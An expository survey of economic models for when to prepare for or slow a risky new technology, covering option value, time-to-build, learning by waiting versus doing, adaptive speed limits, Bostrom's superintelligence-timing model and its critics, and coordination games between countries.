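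Economists use *quasi-option value* to mean the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, it requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Someone who will know no more in ten years than today therefore gains no quasi-option value by waiting.

For the wilderness, not building is both the cautious choice and the one that delays spending. With pollution, the cautious choice requires spending, because protecting the environment costs money. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs two irreversibilities. Spending on pollution control is hard to recover, which favours waiting, but the damage from pollution is hard to undo, which favours acting.

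In his example, a society can pay $2 billion to stop emitting 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and the pollution decays by 2% a year. After ten years people will learn whether the harm is $10 or $30 a ton, with equal chances. The interest rate is 4%. Acting now has benefits of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. But society could wait the ten years and then act only if the harm turns out to be high.

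| In billions of dollars | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| Pollution decays by 1% a year | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost later | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 per ton | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |

The first column of figures is the money that society expects to save by spending later or never, and the second is the extra harm it expects in the meantime and afterwards. The two amounts are nearly equal in the original example, so small changes reverse whether it is better to act now or wait. Making the harm last longer favours acting now, though partly just because longer-lasting pollution does more damage in total, which raises the benefits of acting from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Making the spending recoverable also favours acting now, because society can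 cancel the policy if the news is good.

In the last row, waiting becomes much more attractive even though the worst case is worse. This is because Pindyck keeps the average harm at $20, so the best case is better, and that is the case in which a society regrets having acted early. People who argue from a frightening worst case seldom keep the average fixed. If someone discovers that the worst case is worse than expected and learns nothing new about the best case, the average harm goes up, which is a reason to act.

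Even completely irreversible harm doesn't always justify acting early. In a second model by Pindyck, society can adopt the policy at any time and the pollution never decays. With his main set of figures, it is still best to wait until the benefits are more than twice the cost. But the harm in this model builds up gradually, so waiting a year too long adds only a little to it. Society would have much less room to wait if a technology did most of its damage soon after arriving.

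Recoverable spending also lowers the threshold in the three-act table, much as side benefits do. If the government could resell half of its unused preparations when the technology failed to arrive, the threshold would fall from 2.3% to about 1.2%.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes precaution as buying an option. He contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". On this view, regulators who act first give something up now to stay flexible in case the harm turns out to be large. This describes some preparations well. A government that trains inspectors, for example, can decide later whether to use them. But Sunstein also warns that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A country that delays drilling for oil by five years never gets back the five years in which it could have had the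 oil. A moratorium on a useful technology also loses years of benefits for good, so irreversibility is a reason against the moratorium as well as for it.

### Why expecting to learn may delay prevention

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that whether a society should be more careful now because it expects to learn more about a danger later depends on people's attitude to risk.

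In their model, people consume a useful product in two periods. The product may turn out to be toxic, in which case part of what people consume in the first period still does damage in the second. Before the second period begins, researchers report on how toxic it is. Prevention means consuming less in the first period. The question is whether people should consume less in that period if they expect the report to be more informative.

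A better report lets people adjust their later consumption to the facts, so they can expect to be better off in the second period and have less need to sacrifice now. But it also makes their future more variable, because they will respond strongly to whatever the report contains, and some people consume less now to guard against a variable future.

The utility function *v*, which gives the satisfaction people get from each level of consumption, determines which effect is larger. *Absolute risk aversion*, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly someone dislikes risk. *Absolute prudence*, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more someone saves when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information brings prevention forward only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, *P* > 2*A*.

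Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that people feel the same about gambling a given share of their wealth however rich they are. Then *v*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where a higher *γ* means a stronger dislike of risk. Differentiating gives

- *v*′ = *x*^(−*γ*), *v*″ = −*γx*^(−*γ*−1) and *v*‴ = *γ*(*γ* + 1)*x*^(−*γ*−2)
- *A* = *γ*/*x* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*x*

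So *P* > 2*A* means *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or ***γ* < 1**. Someone with *γ* = 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would double or halve their wealth. Expecting to learn makes people more careful now if they would gladly take that bet, and less careful if they would refuse it. Most people would probably refuse, but the evidence on *γ* is poor. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100.

The result changes when people can't undo what they have done. Gollier and colleagues model this by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic product faster than it decays. If *γ* is below 1, this constraint gives people another reason to consume less. In a numerical example with a *γ* of 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. If *γ* is 2, the constraint still favors consuming less, but better information otherwise favors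 consuming more, so consumption can rise or fall depending on how much the information improves. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also finds that irreversibility doesn't always make people more cautious. The exception in that paper occurs when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

People with a high *γ* may still have excellent reasons to prevent the harm. Gollier and colleagues compare a society that expects to learn with one that doesn't, so their result undermines only the argument that the prospect of learning is itself a reason to start early. The result applies most directly to dangers that build up with use, because in their model each unit consumed adds a little to the damage.

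### Lead time and warning time

Pindyck's firm can start production as soon as it invests, but most projects take years to complete, and that delay can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) summarises a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange in which a firm earns nothing until a fixed period after it invests. Greater uncertainty about demand can lead this firm to invest sooner, because if it waits to see high demand, it will miss the first years of it. The firm can also abandon a project halfway, which limits its losses if demand disappoints and makes an early start safer.

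The effect is modest, so long lead times weaken the case for waiting without eliminating it. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, calculated when an electricity company should add capacity, using figures typical of the industry. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty about demand made the company wait longer. When it took eight years, uncertainty made far less difference, and for plausible figures it brought investment slightly forward. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, simplified the Bar-Ilan and Strange model enough to solve it with algebra. In this version, uncertainty always discourages investment if the build time is short. If the build time is long, some uncertainty encourages investment and a great deal discourages it. The range of uncertainty that encourages investment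 widens as the build time increases.

Lead times are often uncertain too. The Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor in Finland, one of Jeon and Nishihara's examples, was due in 2009 and came into service 13 years late. They show that a firm should invest sooner when it doesn't know how long building will take, because with interest it gains more from finishing early than it loses from finishing late. At 5%, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, while $100 that is equally likely to come in five or fifteen years is worth about $63 on average. A government preparing for a danger can't count on that, because finishing five years after the danger arrives may be a disaster and finishing five years before it may bring no benefit. But it still has reason to start sooner, to leave a margin for delays.

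The harm from waiting to prepare depends on how lead time compares with warning time. Suppose passing a law and training and equipping inspectors takes six years, and a reliable warning comes two years before the technology arrives. A government that waits for the warning will be ready four years after arrival. If each unready year does $10 billion of harm, waiting causes $40 billion of harm that an early start would have prevented. The three-act table, where the threshold was 2.3%, uses this figure. The same formula gives the thresholds for other warning times.

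| Warning time | Unready years after arrival | Extra harm from waiting | Threshold probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years or more | 0 | $0 | 33% |
| 4 years | 2 | $20 billion | 4.3% |
| 2 years | 4 | $40 billion | 2.3% |
| None | 6 | $60 billion | 1.6% |

The biggest change comes between the first row and the second. If the warning is long enough, waiting is sensible unless arrival is fairly likely. If the warning is just two years too short, a 5% chance of arrival justifies starting early. Cryptographers use a similar comparison, Mosca's inequality, to decide how soon to replace codes that a quantum computer could break.

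Waiting can still cause harm when the average warning is as long as the lead time. If the warning is equally likely to come two or ten years ahead, the average is six years, which matches the lead time. But the government is four years late half the time and gains nothing from the spare years in the other half. The expected harm from waiting is $20 billion and the threshold is 4.3%, the same as if the warning always came four years ahead. Warning time also counts only from when the government acts. If specialists recognise a signal in January and a legislature accepts it two years later, two years of warning time are lost.

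The table assumes that the technology is at least six years away. If it is only three years away, a government that starts today will still be unready for three years after arrival. One that waits for a two-year warning will start a year from now and be unready for four. Starting today therefore avoids only one year of harm, or $10 billion, and the threshold rises to 7.7%. Short timelines make arrival more likely soon, but they also reduce the benefit of starting slow preparations early, which strengthens the case for measures that work quickly.

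### Preparing in stages

Another reason to wait is that today's preparations may be out of date by the time anyone needs them. Andrew Kennedy's "wait calculation" (2006) deals with an extreme case, a voyage to another star. If spacecraft keep getting faster, a crew that leaves generations from now may overtake one that leaves today.

The crew should leave once waiting another year would save no more than a year of travel. Suppose the journey would take 1,000 years with today's engines and speeds rise by 1% a year. Next year's ship would take about 990 years, so by waiting one year the crew arrives about nine years sooner. After about 230 years, the journey would take about 100 years, and waiting another year would save only about one year of travel. A crew that leaves then arrives about 330 years from now instead of 1,000. In general, the crew should leave when the travel time, in years,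 equals one divided by the yearly rate of progress.

The same logic applies to any preparation that gets cheaper or better by itself, such as buying computers for a project that won't begin for years. It depends on two conditions that often fail for early preparation. The star has to stay where it is, but a technology may arrive before the better preparation is ready. Engines also have to improve even if nobody flies, but people acquire some skills only by practising.

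*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes both obsolescence and practice in a model of firms adopting AI. A firm can deploy an AI system fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. If it runs a pilot or waits, it can decide whether to deploy after seeing how much AI has improved. Full deployment brings in income immediately, but the firm gets only a share of later improvements because it has built its systems around today's models. A pilot brings in no income but makes the firm better at using later AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing about its own work.

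Tewari illustrates the model with invented figures, in which the quality of AI today is 1, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected future quality | Share of improvement kept | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

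When the firm keeps only 20% of later improvements, the pilot is the best choice, and its lead over full deployment grows from 0.215 to 0.710 as expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also gives the firm more reason to delay committing to today's version. If the firm can design a system that is easy to upgrade, it should deploy now. Greater uncertainty about future quality also raises the value of piloting and waiting but doesn't change the value of full deployment, because only a firm that hasn't committed can still decide against deployment if quality turns out to be poor.

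A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, which in the first row of the table means a cost below about 0.22. Tewari points out that what a firm learns from a polished demonstration built around one model's quirks may be useless with the next model, while knowing how to measure quality or handle exceptions will probably remain useful. Tewari's simple model treats easy upgrading as free and assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates.

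In this model, a firm that waits can at worst make no profit. A society that waits may suffer harm, so a pilot needs testing using the preparation table. Suppose a government can spend $0.2 billion now on the slowest steps, such as drafting the law and training a small team. If a warning comes, it spends another $2.5 billion and suffers damage of $35 billion, compared with $20 billion after full early preparation and $60 billion after late preparation.

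| Average loss, in billions of dollars | 0.5% chance of arrival | 2% chance | 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare early | 1.10 | 1.40 | **3.00** |
| Prepare in stages | 0.39 | **0.95** | 3.95 |
| Prepare late | **0.32** | 1.26 | 6.30 |

Preparing in stages is the best choice when the probability of arrival is between about 0.8% and 4.6%. It is not a dominant strategy, because it wastes $0.2 billion if the technology never arrives and does less good than full early preparation if the technology does arrive. But having this option narrows the range of probabilities in which full early preparation is best. At 3%, for example, full early preparation is better than waiting but worse than preparing in stages.

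### From factories to new technologies

There is some evidence that firms behave as these models predict. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that the theory's trigger price explains the timing and size of Canadian copper mines' investments in added capacity well. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) reports that American manufacturers invest less when uncertainty is greater, as the theory predicts when they can't recover their spending.

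Copper mines are an easy case for these models because an owner can use copper's long price history to estimate how much the price will fluctuate, and can check the price every day while deciding. A transformative technology has no such record, and it may arrive only once. Pindyck notes that when no traded asset moves in step with a project's value, as may happen with an entirely new product, there is no theory for choosing the right discount rate. In McDonald and Siegel's figures, raising the interest rate from 2% to 5% lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.56. An exact trigger for AI preparation would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

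The models are more useful for testing arguments. Uncertainty is a poor reason to wait if we won't learn anything in time to act on it. The argument that we should act because the harm would be irreversible is incomplete until someone also counts the spending that can't be recovered. Anyone arguing for starting now should name the step that would take too long if left until the warning.

These models also leave out other decision-makers. Pindyck mentions that a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor, and Tewari represents competition only as a fixed penalty for delay. In both cases, one decision-maker faces a world that does not react to its choices. Nearly all of these models also assume that information arrives with time, as next year's widget price does. People may be able to learn some of what they most want to know about a new technology only by building and using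 it, in which case a society that waits for that information before going ahead will not get it.

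## Models of slowing a technology in order to learn about it

One way to prepare for a technology is to hold it back while people find out whether it is safe. This gives up the good that the technology would have done in the meantime, which is *C* in the simplest payoff table. A stockpile goes to waste if the technology never arrives, but a ban on something that nobody can build gives up almost nothing. A ban gives up a lot when the technology is ready, useful and harmless. As long as that case is possible, holding back doesn't dominate going ahead. Whether it is the better bet depends largely on how people learn about the danger.

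### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

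Society learns simply because time passes. In the paper's example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

***N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]**

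- *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ.
- *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly chance of it striking if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

The bracketed term is the present value of everything a stuck sector loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

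Adoption is gradual because *δ* differs between sectors. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and others should follow as *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% and *η* at one half, and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. With these figures, their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched.

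| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The slow start results partly from the assumption that the two technologies are equally productive in year zero, so a sector that switches immediately gains nothing at first.

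The faster-growing technology gets an earlier start but takes longer to spread to every sector. One reason for the slower spread is that its damage also grows faster. A harm that costs $1 billion in its first year and grows with the technology adds up to $71 billion in today's money if growth is 2.6%, and to $500 billion if growth is 3.8%. The other reason is that more of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so delaying it by a few years loses a smaller share of them.

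This result is sensitive to the discount rate, so faster growth can call for slower adoption but doesn't always. The $500 billion figure is so large because growth of 3.8% is almost as high as the discount rate of 4%. At a discount rate of 5%, the order reverses, and the same formula has the faster technology spreading to every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36.

Private firms would switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and allow it in the others.

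### Learning by doing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the date of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society would learn of the danger just as quickly if nobody used it. They make this assumption mostly for simplicity. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) shows how much the results depend on it.

In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. In an example with invented figures, full adoption brings benefits of 1 per period, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage of 4. The planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If the planner learns nothing between the periods, it should adopt fully when the probability of harm is below 25% and not at all when it is higher.

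The planner might learn by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning". Suppose laboratory tests have a 50% chance of revealing a harm before the second period, whether or not anyone is using the technology. Or the planner might learn by doing, in which case the chance of discovering a harm equals first-period adoption as a share of full adoption. The table shows how much the planner should adopt in the first period.

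| Probability of harm | How the planner learns | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Not at all | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | By waiting | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | By doing | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| 27% | By waiting | 0% | 0% |
| 27% | By doing | 100% | 45% |

When the probability of harm is 27% and adoption can be undone, the planner should adopt nothing in the first period if it can learn about the technology without using it, but should adopt fully if it can learn only through use. Using the technology loses 0.08 on average in the first period, but the planner then knows whether it is harmful and continues only if it isn't, which is worth 0.66. With these figures, the planner should go ahead if 1 − 4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means a probability of harm, *p*, below 39%.

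If adoption can't be undone, both ways of learning make an optimistic planner more careful, but they still lead to different policies. At 20%, a planner who learns by waiting should hold the technology back completely, while one who learns by doing should adopt most of it. At 27%, the planner who learns by doing should try the technology on a moderate scale, for much the same reason that Tewari's firm runs a pilot.

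Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans points out that regulators already test drugs and building materials before allowing their use, and that testing works when a product behaves in the world much as it does in the test. Testing works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour only after millions of people have used it for a while.

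Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If the damage in the example were 100 instead of 4, learning by doing would raise the highest acceptable probability of harm only from 1% to 1.9%, and if the harm were extinction, nobody would survive to use what was learned.

Gans also considers preparations that reduce the damage without slowing the technology, such as better cybersecurity or a time-stamped archive of historical records that nobody could later falsify with AI. These partly substitute for learning, because a society that has already limited the damage gains less from discovering the harm early, whether by rushing to use the technology or by waiting for test results.

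### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn in both ways at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both into one model. They represent a technology's history as a path on a chart, with time on the horizontal axis and the technology's scale on the vertical axis. The path can rise or stay level, but it can't fall, because they assume that nobody can scale a technology back down.

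Moving right on this chart brings learning by waiting, and moving up brings learning by doing. Someone who has used a technology widely for one year and someone who has used it sparingly for five may each know things the other doesn't. Even if they pooled their knowledge, they could miss a side effect that appears only after five years of wide use.

A firm chooses the path, and a regulator tries to influence that choice. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, because it takes more of the gains if the technology is good or suffers less of the harm if it is bad. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare all the taxes, payments and limits that the regulator could impose, and their results favour an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology, and the firm can choose any scale up to the cap without penalty. For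 example, the regulator might allow a million users this year and ten million next year if no harm has appeared. The regulator finds the right cap by working out what scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

Their first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case, across everything the firm might know and any such difference between its interests and society's. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice of scale. In the other cases, the firm may stay below the cap because of something it has learned. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, any news that persuades the firm to hold back is also a reason for society to want less of the technology, so the firm's extra knowledge can only improve on the regulator's plan.

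The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case. Any other rule with an equally good worst case sets the same cap but adds payments below it. If those payments encourage the firm to move closer to the cap, the regulator will later want to remove that incentive, because a firm that has bad news should be free to stop early.

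Time-consistency here means that no other rule weakly dominates the speed limit. This is a much weaker property than dominance, because society would do better with no limit if the firm already knows that the technology is safe. The guarantee also covers only the regulator's uncertainty about the *firm*. The regulator still needs to estimate the probability that the technology is harmful, and will set the speed limit badly if that initial estimate is poor.

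Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases in which time allows people to reduce the harm as well as learn about it, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines. A harmful technology then has some chance of becoming beneficial in each period, and this chance is no higher, and may be lower, when the technology is in wider use. Going slowly now therefore helps with reducing harm as well as with learning, and both theorems still hold once the regulator takes this second benefit into account. But in this extension the repairs happen by themselves as time passes. Real laws and vaccines need people to work on them, so this kind of preparation requires that work as well as a speed limit.

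### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in lives. He takes a *person-affecting* view, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years adds up to roughly 40 expected years.

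When delay is possible, Bostrom weighs the deaths during the delay against the progress of safety research. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after one. It is worth waiting as long as

***rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁**

The left side, *rp*, is how fast the chance of catastrophe is falling. The right side is roughly the chance of dying in the coming year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. For example, if the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the left side is about 5.3% and the right side is 1.2%, so it is worth waiting. The two sides become equal after 9.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is down to 19%. By then, about a fifth of the people alive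 at the start have died.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
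| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the danger is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Delay doesn't help if research makes no progress, and a short delay is enough if progress is very fast.

Some of these answers depend on how people value the future. With a danger of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a mild aversion to risk raises it to 4.4 years.

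Bostrom's practical conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. It comes from a version of his model in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the danger falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years if the danger today is 50%, and less than four months if it is 20%. Going quickly at first is a form of learning by doing, since nobody can study the system until it is built, but researchers study it before the public uses it.

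If society could also choose when to reach AGI, speeding up would often be best in this model. With a danger of 20% in the same scenario, the best choice would be to have the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. In such cases, slowing development early is the wrong way to prepare, because it delays the period when safety work is most productive.

Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers. Computer chips may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. He thinks a pause is safest when a leading developer gives up part of its own lead, because the pause then ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says such leads are currently only a few months long.

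### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom's simple model counts only people alive today, so it doesn't treat extinction as worse than the deaths it involves. He notes that *p* could stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so a 90% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 90% of people. Many people would think extinction far worse because it would also end humanity's future.

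In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that the model leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and reduces what people want to their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, arguing that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

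Bostrom answers some of this in advance. He makes no policy recommendation and writes that the best timing overall would depend on important factors he leaves out. Häggström considers this a way of denying responsibility for a reckless conclusion, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis before one that includes future people. Bostrom also argues that people's concern for their families makes little difference, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake, but this argument covers only people who are already alive.

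Bostrom reached a very different result in a 2003 paper that counted everyone who might ever live. In that analysis, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. So the case for haste depends heavily on the person-affecting premise. It also depends on superintelligence being the only route to much longer lives. If medicine reduced death rates just as much without superintelligence, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% danger would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1.

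### The unmeasured value of a delay

These models show that restraint can be the better choice even for a society that is indifferent to risk and wants the technology's benefits. But a delay is worthwhile only if people learn or fix something during it, and nobody has reliable figures for how much they would.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the values in their model are hugely uncertain. They assume, for instance, that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back after a disaster. If only a tenth were stuck, their slower-growing technology should spread to every sector in about 22 years instead of 43. Gans's answer depends on how much of the harm laboratory tests would reveal, which he doesn't try to estimate. There is a little more evidence on the downside of restraint. He cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension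 of product liability law became possible, which suggests that even the prospect of stricter rules can slow innovation.

For AI, the most important unknown is how much safety a month of research produces. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured this. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a fixed ceiling and also to delay development by at most a year. The example starts in the future, when AI can fully automate software engineering. Gan assumes that going from there to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

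In this example, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan infers the productivity of research from another of the group's judgements, that careful regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. At that productivity, a developer putting all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, but it also needs some of its computing power to build the system. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises.

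One plan that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop at the normal pace, as long as research is at least 69% as productive. Even at 69%, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months, a loss Gan values at 13% of the benefits they would otherwise have received over five years.

Gan's pause begins as soon as AI can automate software engineering, while Bostrom's begins only once AGI exists. Pausing early is attractive in Gan's example because the first system is less dangerous to live with than later ones, and because Gan assumes that what researchers learn from it will protect people equally well from later systems. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more from the finished system. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends partly on how well safety research on weak systems applies to strong ones, which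 is another assumption in these models.

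## Models with several decision-makers

No real government or company can decide for everyone when to launch a superintelligence, as Bostrom's planner can, so what each gains by preparing depends on what the others do. A pause achieves little if a rival carries on, and a safety programme may be unnecessary if a rival publishes the same research first. Whether preparing is a dominant strategy depends on who benefits from it and who is harmed.

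### Four two-player games

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to prepare, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows one country's payoffs in four games, using invented numbers. The other country's payoffs mirror them.

| | Both prepare | It prepares alone | Only the other prepares | Neither prepares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared protection | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
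| Joint protection | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivalry | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Private protection | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In *shared protection*, each of two countries can pay 3 to prepare, and each payment gives both countries a benefit of 2. If the other country pays, a country gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 by paying and 2 by not paying. If the other doesn't pay, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 by paying and 0 by not paying. Not preparing is therefore strictly dominant, yet both countries end up with 0 when they could each have had 1 if both had prepared. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Enjoying a benefit that others pay for is called *free-riding*. The lost benefit grows with the number of countries. With ten countries, a payment of 3 would bring total benefits of 20, but the country that pays would still get only 2. Monitoring for new diseases and openly published safety research are preparations of this kind.

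In *joint protection*, each country can pay 3, and both receive 5 only if both pay. A levee with a section on each country's land works like this, because water comes in if either section is missing. Paying leaves a country with 2 if the other pays and −3 if it doesn't, while not paying always leaves it with 0, so neither choice is dominant. Both paying and neither paying are *Nash equilibria*, meaning outcomes in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Paying has the higher expected payoff for a country that thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pay.

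In *rivalry*, preparing lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that prepares alone also takes 3 from the other. If the other country prepares, a country gets −1 by preparing and −3 by not preparing. If the other doesn't, it gets 2 by preparing and 0 by not preparing. Preparing is therefore strictly dominant, but if both prepare, their gains cancel out and both are worse off than if neither had. Arms programmes can have this structure, as can buying up scarce supplies. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first helped to launch the American project.

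Finally, in *private protection*, a country that gives up 3 gets 5 for itself, whatever the other does. Preparing is dominant and harms nobody. Brogan's advice to use a password manager fits this game fairly well, as does keeping backups.

The same measure can create different games depending on the players' preferences. A moratorium on superintelligence is joint protection if every developer prefers to comply as long as the others do. If each developer would rather break the moratorium and get ahead while the others comply, universal compliance is not an equilibrium.

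These payoffs are averages over whether the technology arrives, so they depend on how likely it is. The 5 in the private game might be a 10% chance of averting a loss of 50. At a 5% chance, the benefit would be only 2.5, and *not* preparing would be dominant. Even at 10%, a country that prepares has wasted 3 if the technology never comes, so an option can be dominant against other players without being dominant across states of the world.

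An outside authority can change which choice is dominant. In the shared game, a fine of more than 1 for not preparing would make preparing dominant. In the joint game, the authority could make preparing weakly dominant by promising to refund any country that pays alone, and it would owe nothing if both paid. Stopping the rivalry would take a penalty of more than 2 on preparing, which is hard to impose on countries with no authority above them.

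### Protection that others can undo

Many security measures protect the buyer only partly, because danger can still come in through somebody else. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening stops a bomb in a bag checked in with the airline itself, but not one in a bag transferred from the other airline. A bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag started in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

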